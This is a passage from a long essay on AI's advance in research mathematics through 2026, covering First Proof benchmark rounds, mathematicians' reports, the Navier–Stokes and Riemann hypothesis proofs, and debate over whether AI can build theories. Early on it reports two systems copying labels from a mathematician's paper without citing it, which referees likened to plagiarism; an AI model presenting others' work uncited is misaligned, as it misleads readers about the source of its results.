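One of the seven shows how little difference there can be between finding an existing proof and producing a new one. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved in a 2025 paper that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide if you want to twist it and glue its ends together to make a Möbius band. For First Proof he set a variant in which the pieces of the strip stretch and shrink, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three systems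 solved it, all by translating his proof into the new setting. Two of them copied the labels from his paper without citing it, which the referees noted would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission.

How long a problem had taken people did not reliably predict whether AI could solve it. Larry Guth of MIT had spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on his problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. Three mathematicians had needed four or five weeks for a problem about an equation with random noise, and one system solved it in a new way that impressed the referees. Two mathematicians in different fields could have tried the same system in the same week and reached opposite conclusions about its ability.

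Abouzaid and colleagues also found that the systems tended to explain the routine parts of an argument in detail and give too little detail on the hardest step. The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in eight of ChatGPT's ten answers. Such errors matter to people who use AI mainly to search the literature, though anyone who reads the recommended book, as Neckrasov does, should soon notice if it is the wrong one.

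The next round took place in October, with new problems and human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers graded it at the institute Avigad directs. Wrong answers now counted against a system, to encourage it to leave a problem blank when it had no good solution. First Proof (2026) announced the leading scores on 14 October, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the rest:

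| System | Main models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Astra cost $36 for all ten problems. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 and solved two fewer. With only ten problems in each round, a gain of two could be partly luck. But this time at least one system solved each problem, including the kind that no system solved in June. The writing improved less, and the reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers.

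### What other mathematicians reported

Timothy Gowers found AI much more capable than most of the people in the article did. On 8 May, two months before the congress, he wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that the model had produced "PhD-level research in an hour or so" with no serious mathematical input from him. He judged the result worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", in a passage quoted by Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026). Later, GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He found this "not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

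Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, spent a full day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would once have taken him weeks. The Decoder quotes him as saying that in his area the best models are "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student". He increasingly felt like a conductor who no longer also had to be the whole orchestra.

Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité is more reserved, although he uses AI a great deal and had newer models available. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, published in October, Idrissi (2026) says the models still need "considerable supervision". When one gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't count their agreement as confirmation, because different models can make the same mistake. He worries most about small errors in otherwise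 sensible mathematics, such as an extra assumption introduced halfway or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, made a similar complaint in June to Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, saying it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right".

These reports conflict less than they seem to. Gowers and Saha were using the model that produced passing answers to about half of First Proof's June problems. A model like that will sometimes do weeks of work in an hour and sometimes give a convincing but wrong answer, and the user has to check which. Gowers also works in combinatorics, which includes graph theory, and The Decoder cites the mathematician Trefor Bazett's observation that AI does especially well there.

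### Why AI looked weaker to its users

The people Williams interviewed called AI helpful in limited ways during the same summer that it disproved two famous conjectures. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) helps make sense of this by treating the claim that AI can do research as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields with some rate of success. People who disagree about AI often have different specifics in mind, such as different tools, tasks or success rates.

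One missing detail is which model the interviewees used. The unit distance result in May and the ten results in August came from OpenAI systems that only the company could use. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that current models could write proofs of three or four pages at most. That is enough for one step in a larger paper, which is how the interviewees used them. OpenAI's ten August proofs average about 25 pages. The internal systems' advantage didn't last long, since by October First Proof was testing a public version of Astra.

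Money matters even when everyone has the same model. ProofCouncil's nine solutions in October cost $1,888, over 50 times as much as running Astra alone. That is about $190 per problem attempted, nearly what Neckrasov pays for a month of Codex.

The choice of problem probably explains more. On 6 October OpenAI released AI solutions and partial solutions to hundreds of open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, fully solving 63% of those. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. Google DeepMind's agent had a similar record on a smaller scale. Besides solving nine of 353 Erdős problems, it proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole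 numbers, according to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026).

A company can make headlines by solving one problem in eleven, because it doesn't much matter which one. Castillo-Ramirez, however, needed one particular automaton. At that success rate, a mathematician with a single hard question usually won't get an answer. AI is much more likely to solve questions the size of First Proof's, which is a good reason to give it parts of a project rather than the whole.

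The last difference is in how people prompt the AI. Neckrasov's detailed instructions make mistakes easier to spot, but they also stop the AI from trying something he wouldn't have thought of. The unit distance construction came from a model that was free to go against what Erdős and most experts believed. Persistence also helps. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos think they solved two of the February problems with AI, and their advice in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* begins with "One prompt isn't enough". A harness automates that persistence, but a more elaborate one isn't always better. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used Astra in October, and one solved two more problems than Astra did alone while the other solved three fewer.

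Most mathematicians will never build a harness, and many may not have tried the ordinary version long enough to judge it. Saha thought most of his colleagues didn't realise AI could already do what it had done for him in a day.

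## Will AI soon do mathematicians' present work better than they do?

Tsimerman told Understanding AI he was confident that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". At the press conference the day before, he had said he didn't think the profession would continue in its present form. Deng, on the same panel, expected that "mathematicians will come up with new theories, new ideas, new frameworks" while AI does some of the technical details. He said people will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI gets stronger.

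These forecasts could both be right. Tsimerman was talking about the work mathematicians do now, and Deng accepts that AI will take over a growing share of it. AI could soon outperform people at today's research, and people could then move on to other work. They disagree about how fast this will happen and whether there will be other work to move on to. Tsimerman thinks AI may become better than people at every mathematical task, including asking good questions and explaining the answers. Deng's forecast requires that AI remain unable to do at least one important task.

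### Ellenberg's argument

Williams connects Deng's view with a passage from Jordan Ellenberg's 2014 book. Ellenberg pointed out that many calculations that used to count as research now earn no more credit than adding up long numbers: "once your laptop can do it, it's not mathematics anymore". Mathematicians had kept just ahead of the computers, "like action heroes outracing a fireball". If machines took over much of today's research too, mathematicians would reclassify that as computation. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

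1. Machines take over mathematical work one kind at a time.
2. Once a machine can do a certain kind of work, mathematicians stop calling it research and call it computation.
3. There is always other mathematics worth doing that people do better than machines, and they can move to it in time.
4. So mathematicians will always have research to do.

History supports this quite well. In the mid-19th century the French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent about 20 years working out a formula for the Moon's motion by hand. In 1970 three researchers repeated the calculation on a computer in about 20 hours and found only a few errors. Nobody would spend two decades on such a calculation now, but people who study the motion of planets and moons still have plenty to do.

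A more recent case involves work that looks more like proof. Take the row 1, 3, 3, 1 of Pascal's triangle, the pattern in which each number is the sum of the two above it. The squares of these numbers add up to 20, which is the middle number of the row 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1. In general, the squares of the numbers in row n add up to the middle number of row 2n. Mathematicians used to prove such identities one at a time, often with some ingenuity. Around 1990 Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger developed methods that let a computer prove a huge class of them. Combinatorics, the field these identities belong to, grew afterwards.

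The argument depends on the premise that people always keep an advantage somewhere, and reclassifying work doesn't protect that advantage. If "mathematics" means whatever machines can't do yet, machines can never take it over, but there could eventually be no mathematics left for people to do. Ellenberg allowed for this when he wrote that mathematics would probably be fine unless machines completely surpassed people's mental powers and ended civilisation. Tsimerman doesn't really contradict him, since he thinks the first of those conditions may soon be met.

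The premise could also fail while people still had an advantage, if AI improved faster than they could retrain. Delaunay's methods stayed useful for a century. A doctorate takes about four years, so a student who chooses a speciality because AI is bad at it needs AI to stay bad at it for at least that long.

Chess is the obvious case against Ellenberg. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for some years afterwards a person working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Then the programs became so strong that the person's suggestions stopped helping. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster describing the events of September 2026 as "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison isn't perfect, because mathematicians are free to change the question, whereas chess players can't decide to play for something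 other than checkmate.

Williams thought that if progress had stopped in August, mathematicians would have concentrated on what AI did badly, such as finding new ideas, and used it to speed up their routine work. That may be a little optimistic, because Gowers had already seen a model produce a thesis chapter's worth of research in about an hour. Supervisors would have had trouble finding problems for their students even if AI had never improved again. Williams didn't expect progress to stop, though, and quoted Greg Burnham's complaint that mathematicians tend to comment on what AI can do now "without trying to understand the trajectory".

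### Navier–Stokes and the October results

Progress sped up instead. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force. A second equation rules out compressing the fluid. The term (u·∇)u describes how a moving fluid carries its own motion along, which can squeeze fast movement into a smaller and smaller space. The friction term, νΔu, evens out differences in speed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute asked whether the flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether a smooth flow under a smooth force can develop a "singularity", where the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. This is one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

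On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, with a version in Lean, that a singularity can form. The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow from infinitely many layers. As Tao (2026) explained that day on Mastodon, each layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower layers amplify exponentially until it dominates the flow. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but when Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa added the layers, the total force was too rough for the prize, and AI found a way to keep it smooth.

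About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and sent each other almost five million messages, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computing at several million dollars, over a thousand times what the company said its ten August solutions had cost. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28 August, eleven days before the announcement.

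Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released AI-assisted proofs of closely related results. They released them earlier than they wanted because OpenAI had heard about their progress. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours about the pair prompted its attempt. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may also have benefited from work the two had done using the company's models.

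Few people expected this in July. By 3 September Tao (2026) considered it "increasingly realistic" that someone would publish a mainly AI-generated solution, and one appeared five days later. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again relying heavily on AI, released a proof that the fluid can break down, forming a singularity, even without an outside force. Tao (2026) outlines the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer finds an approximate solution, and a rigorous argument then shows that there is an exact one close to it.

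The 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October came from the same internal model. Dent (2026) reported in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results took one agent and a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof had taken an enormous team of agents. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

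The collection included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which you have to colour every point, and each link has a rule that fixes the colour at one end once you've chosen the colour at the other. If it's possible to obey every rule, you can easily find out how by trying each colour at one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard once a few rules have to be broken. With enough colours, even telling a network where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can would be as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

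The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent while reading the model's version. She found a "completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the argument, irrelevant citations, and writing so bad that she needed AI's help to read the paper.

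### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics until November, is about how regularly the primes are distributed. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, overestimates that count by only about 1,700. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. For a billion, the error must be less than about 26,100 if the hypothesis is true.

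Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859, in terms of the zeta function. This starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians can extend to almost all complex numbers s. His hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s that makes the function zero lies on the vertical line where the real part of s is 1/2.

In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. It failed, but it raised the proportion of these zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This described the August result fairly, because proving that most zeros are on the line doesn't rule out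 exceptions, but it was a poor guide to how long a proof would take.

On 20 November, Alpöge released an apparent proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper, and also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of similar functions. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before the release asked him whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. He answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more.

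The Lean statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several separately written programs checked every step. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and found no errors. He also reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that by 25 November a group at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines.

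Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

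On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who believed he had proved the generalised hypothesis without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added a note that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Checking proofs is also part of mathematicians' present work, and AI seems to have done it much faster here.

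### The week after

Soon afterwards, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s, which specialists write as VP ≠ VNP. It's about two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Bigger tables have similar formulas with many more terms. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so the determinant of an n by n table takes only about n³ steps, but nobody knows a way to compute the permanent in many fewer than 2ⁿ. For a table with 100 rows, that's about a million steps for the determinant and about 10³⁰ for the permanent.

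Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. One of OpenAI's August results had raised the proven minimum number of steps, but not enough to settle the conjecture. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the new minimum from Anthropic's proof is roughly n raised to a power that grows like the cube root of log n. That eventually exceeds every fixed power of n but is far below 2ⁿ.

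On 24 November OpenAI settled how fast two n by n matrices (tables of numbers) can be multiplied. The school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the power from 3 to about 2.81, and others lowered it further over the next half-century. OpenAI's October collection lowered it to 9/4, and the November proof shows that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the November proof more shocking than the October result. Proving that every method needs a power above 2 had seemed to him not much easier than the biggest problem in his field.

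Another result got less attention but is more relevant to the working lives of mathematicians. The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster way to choose the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. The method uses no randomness, and its running time is proportional to the size of the network. People had wanted such a method for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. The three write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas. Their own work was to check, simplify and clarify its argument.

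### How the forecasts have held up

Tsimerman's forecast looks much more plausible in December than it did in July, at least for proving and disproving statements. No human mathematician has ever matched what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in the three months from September to November. British mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates, 2026).

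It's less clear whether AI is "robustly" superhuman. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 230 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted for the October release. But these were open problems, so people hadn't solved any of them. A system is better than mathematicians if it solves more than they would with the same questions and a reasonable amount of time, and it's hard to believe that any group of people would have solved 230 of these in a few weeks.

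The stronger objection is that proving things is only part of the job. Mathematicians also write papers that other people can follow, cite earlier work properly and choose which questions to pursue. By Moshkovitz's account, the Unique Games paper failed badly at the first two. Some of this may be easy to fix. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, asked Claude for a better-written version of the same proof and got one, according to *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. If another model can improve the writing on request, AI's bad exposition is a weak reason to expect people to keep the job.

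Deng's forecast has held up best in the most famous cases. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the strategy for Navier–Stokes, and AI did what Deng might call the technical details. In another case, Alpöge guided Claude for months. But the Navier–Stokes details made the difference between a respected partial result and solving a million-dollar problem. Deng's forecast will be very hard to prove wrong if work that important counts as a technical detail.

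The October results fit his forecast less well, since a person who types one prompt hasn't supplied a framework. In the paper by Khanna, Putterman and Song, the AI had the ideas and the people dealt with the details, which reverses his division of labour. All three of them used a commercial model, so this doesn't require access to a secret system at an AI company.

Ellenberg's premise that people always keep an advantage somewhere may still hold, because they may remain better at some kinds of mathematics, such as building new theories. But this evidence weakens the assumption that they can move to that work in time. Between May and November, about as long as many journals take to review one paper, AI went from disproving a conjecture in geometry to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

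### Changes of mind

Leslie Ann Goldberg works on combinatorics, probability and theoretical computer science at the University of Oxford. In *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026), she says she didn't predict that AI would solve major problems, and didn't believe it had until she saw it herself at the end of July. Over the next two months, she found that AI could solve some difficult problems from a single prompt, including a few she had tried and failed to solve. The simple prompts she describes name the problem, suggest some earlier work to build on, and tell the model to keep trying and check its results. She now calls the situation an "existential crisis" for mathematics.

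Goldberg doesn't accept Tsimerman's whole picture, though. She expects AI to dominate problem-solving for about 20 years, in what she calls a "mop-up" phase, because it has absorbed all past mathematics, which no person can. Once AI has exhausted what known ideas can achieve, she thinks further progress will need new ideas from people, since she doubts that AI will ever produce them. Her argument is Ellenberg's, except that she expects people to lose their lead for two decades before regaining it.

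She gives no calculation for the 20 years, and the evidence since then is mixed. Aaronson notes that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalisation, which he calls the oldest trick in the book, as one would expect from a system that combines known ideas extremely well. But Moshkovitz, who had spent many years looking for a proof of Unique Games, didn't recognise the code in this one from anything in her field. Goldberg stopped editing the essay on 7 October, the day after the proof came out, to give mathematicians time to absorb OpenAI's collection.

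Gasarch and Fortnow have also admitted to bad predictions. In January 2026 Gasarch thought a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was still 10 to 20 years away. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that computers were a long way from taking one of his papers, filling in the details and verifying the proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he "failed to imagine" that computers would find the proofs themselves in under five years. He added that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next.

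### What is still open

By early December, four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems still had no complete solution: the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which are both about the geometry and arithmetic of polynomial equations; the "mass gap" question about the equations of particle physics; and P versus NP. The Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, is the only one of the seven solved without AI.

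Fortnow considers P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he explains it by imagining that Mark Zuckerberg asks him to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone hands you a list of 300 names, you can quickly check that every pair are friends. But nobody knows how to find such a list much faster than by trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. P versus NP asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them. Like most experts, Fortnow and Aaronson believe that the answer is no, or P ≠ NP.

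They disagree about how soon anyone will prove P ≠ NP. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof "is not far". His main reason was the run of results that week. Researchers have seen VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, and the new proofs that VP ≠ VNP seem to get around the natural proofs barrier. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that a broad class of arguments, which doesn't include diagonalisation, can't prove results like P ≠ NP unless standard kinds of cryptography are insecure.

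A week later Fortnow repeated his long-held prediction that he won't see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Such a proof has to show that every possible fast method fails, including every neural network of a manageable size, and he thinks researchers have no good way to even begin. He compares using language models on the problem to getting a large number of cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the Moon.

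VP ≠ VNP is a much more limited statement than P ≠ NP. It concerns only methods that add and multiply, while a proof of P ≠ NP has to cover everything a computer can do. After the VP ≠ VNP result, Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP is true only from 95% to 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related belief about how slow certain searches have to be.

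But Fortnow's argument is better evidence of the problem's difficulty than of how long it will take to solve. A reader called Patrick objected in the comments that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so being sure it will fail is like being sure that people would fail for centuries. His example was the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. A few hundred years ago, someone could easily have thought it impossible to rule out every other arrangement. Fortnow is right that nobody has a promising approach to P ≠ NP, but Aaronson would have said almost the same about matrix multiplication until 24 November.

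## Can AI invent theories as well as solve problems?

Several of the mathematicians Williams met doubted that AI would be good at "theory-building", which Understanding AI describes as coming up with new definitions and frameworks. If they are right, people will keep the advantage that Deng's optimism depends on, even if AI can settle any conjecture anyone gives it.

Solving a problem means proving or refuting an existing statement, while building a theory means coming up with the ideas that let mathematicians state problems. People often do both at once, as Évariste Galois did around 1830.

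### Galois and the fifth-power equation

The quadratic formula solves any equation of the form ax² + bx + c = 0 with arithmetic and a square root. In the 16th century, Italian mathematicians found more complicated formulas for equations with x³ and x⁴. People then spent more than 250 years looking for one that worked for x⁵, until Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that there isn't one. But some of these equations have solutions that you can write with roots. For example, one solution of x⁵ − 2 = 0 is the fifth root of 2. No such expression solves x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, and nobody yet had a general way to tell the two kinds of equation apart.

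As a teenager, Galois studied the ways of shuffling an equation's solutions that keep every algebraic relation between them true. For example, x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. You can swap √2 with −√2, because both have the square 2, but not with √3, whose square is 3. Only four of the 24 shuffles are allowed, and they form what Galois called a group. He showed that you can write an equation's solutions using arithmetic and roots exactly when its group breaks down, stage by stage, into pieces in which the order of the operations doesn't matter. For x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, all 120 shuffles are allowed, and that group doesn't break down like this.

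This answered the question about equations, but the idea of a group turned out to matter far more. Mathematicians and physicists now use groups to study crystals, particles and codes. Without the idea, nobody could have asked whether non-sofic groups exist, one of the questions OpenAI's model answered in August.

For a long time, no one saw this. Siméon Denis Poisson reviewed Galois's paper for the French Academy of Sciences in 1831 and couldn't follow it. Galois died in a duel the next year, aged 20, and the paper didn't appear in print until 1846.

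Even now, mathematicians tend to get more credit for solving problems than for inventing theories. Bessis, one of Williams's interviewees, sacrificed his most innovative paper partly to concentrate on a more tedious one. The tedious paper used one of his definitions as the "magic ingredient" in proving a well-known conjecture in his field, and it permanently raised his status. He now calls the self who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the self who wrote the definitions, whom he considers a much better mathematician.

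### Why AI might hit a limit

Lean can check whether a proof works, but a definition only has to be consistent. You could call a whole number "tidy" if its digits add up to a multiple of 7. That definition is precise and almost certainly useless, but no program can determine that it's worse than Galois's. *The Second Machine Turn* (2025) calls on mathematicians to fix this by giving "concept" a precise mathematical formulation, as Euclid did for proof. The formulation would have to cover how people discover concepts, carry them from one field to another and eventually drop them.

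The lack of a test matters because companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers. Alberto points out that this is easy in mathematics, the most verifiable of the major areas of knowledge. He thinks this explains why the same models do incredible mathematics and write terrible essays. If he is right, inventing a theory may be more like writing an essay than solving a problem, since nobody can automatically mark a theory or an essay.

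A third reason is that the models learn from existing work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Hulick, in *How AI solved an open math problem*, that the models are "good at combining existing things and combining them very well". This is the weakest reason, because people learn from existing work too. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied the effects of shuffling an equation's solutions about 60 years before Galois.

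The other two reasons are better, but they only make it hard to train AI to build theories, not impossible. Some good definitions are useful immediately, as Galois's were for determining which equations he could solve. A company could reward a model for definitions that shorten proofs in Mathlib, or that help a second model solve problems it couldn't solve before. This would miss ideas that take decades to become useful, but it would reward some good ones.

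### Tsimerman's reply

Tsimerman doubted this limit when Williams asked him about it. He said people first thought that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest mathematics but would never do research. In his view, the supposed limit keeps moving in a predictable direction.

On 28 July, Schreiber (2026), in *Math in the Age of AI*, described AI as a power tool that people would still have to direct. He thought it telling that he had never heard of the conjectures AI was solving, while "the deep structural problems remain open". Less than four months later, AI helped prove a famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis.

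A run of failed predictions is a good reason to be less confident in the next one, but it doesn't show that the next one is wrong. That depends on whether the new task is like the old ones. Contest problems and research problems differ enormously in difficulty, but both start with a stated question that a proof will settle. Progress from one to the other is therefore fairly weak evidence about how AI will do at a task with no question to start from.

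Tsimerman's first example, conversation, supports his argument better. No program can check a conversation the way it checks a sum, but models learned to converse by imitating text and from people's ratings of their replies. Perhaps they could learn to invent theories in a similar way. But almost anyone can rate a reply in a few seconds, and a new theory can be much harder to judge. Poisson was one of the best mathematicians in France, and he failed to see what Galois had done.

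Greg Burnham is more cautious. He thinks the evidence so far fits two scenarios equally well. In one, AI stops improving before it can come up with fundamentally new ideas. In the other, companies keep scaling up training and the models become able to do so. He sympathises with mathematicians who judge AI only by what it can do now, calling this a perspective "a lot of us find very tempting", but he thinks they should look at where its abilities are heading.

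That is good advice about problem-solving, where the sceptics' main mistake was ignoring how fast AI was improving. It's harder to follow for theory-building. First Proof and Epoch AI score how well models solve problems, so anyone can compare one model with the next, but theory-building has no comparable score. Burnham and the people he criticises therefore have no trend to extend. They disagree about whether AI gets better at inventing theories as it gets better at proving theorems, and both sides can only guess.

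Any guess about whether AI can invent theories depends partly on how it became good at mathematics. In Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author write that nobody explicitly designed or planned these abilities, which emerged as models grew more capable. If so, theory-building could emerge too. But Alberto stresses that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent two years paying mathematicians to help train their models. Skills that need this much teaching may not carry over to a task that nobody knows how to teach. Both accounts are partly right. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture had not been trained specifically for mathematics, but its general training had surely included plenty of it.

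### What kind of mathematics AI has done

In their August essay, Schneier and his co-author sort AI's results into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others apply known techniques that human experts on the problem either didn't know or hadn't thought of using. They put the unit distance result in the second group, although it is also a counterexample, because its use of algebraic number theory was what mattered. Thomas Bloom similarly told Hulick that AI is most useful when it can "explore a thousand dead ends" to find the occasional connection that people have missed.

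Schneier and his co-author had not yet seen an AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, but they are confident that AI will eventually be creative enough to do so. They guess that this will happen "sooner rather than later".

OpenAI's Noam Brown agreed with them about current AI. After the company announced its ten results, he wrote that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". He had reason to make the model sound impressive, so his statement is fairly strong evidence. But Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could push the computing "much further". All ten results also answer questions that mathematicians had already asked, so this work gave the model little opportunity to found a new branch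 of mathematics.

The essay's second group is also very broad, since most papers by human mathematicians apply known techniques in new ways too. Aschieri's *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?* separates "analytic" intelligence, which solves problems by adapting known concepts, from "synthetic" intelligence, which creates general new ones, and adds that many mathematicians have had successful careers with the analytic kind. AI's lack of a new framework therefore places it below Galois, but not necessarily below an ordinary professor.

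Most of the autumn's famous results fit the same description. The Navier–Stokes proof repaired a strategy that two people had already developed, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with one of the field's oldest techniques. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to classify because it centres on an unfamiliar code. If other people start using that code, it will begin to look like a new idea rather than something built for one proof.

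It's too early to say whether AI invented a theory to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because there is still no readable version of the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge put the written version at about 60,000 pages, after first joking that it was over 250,000. McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A proof in Lean has to spell out every definition it uses, so any new concept must be somewhere in the code, but Lean doesn't show which definitions are worth learning.

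Many mathematicians expected that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a deep new theory. Whether or not this proof contains one, the result will be awkward for anyone who counts on theory-building to stay human. If it does, AI has helped to build a theory. If it doesn't, the problem didn't need a new theory, and mathematicians have lost one of their best practical reasons for building theories.

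### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

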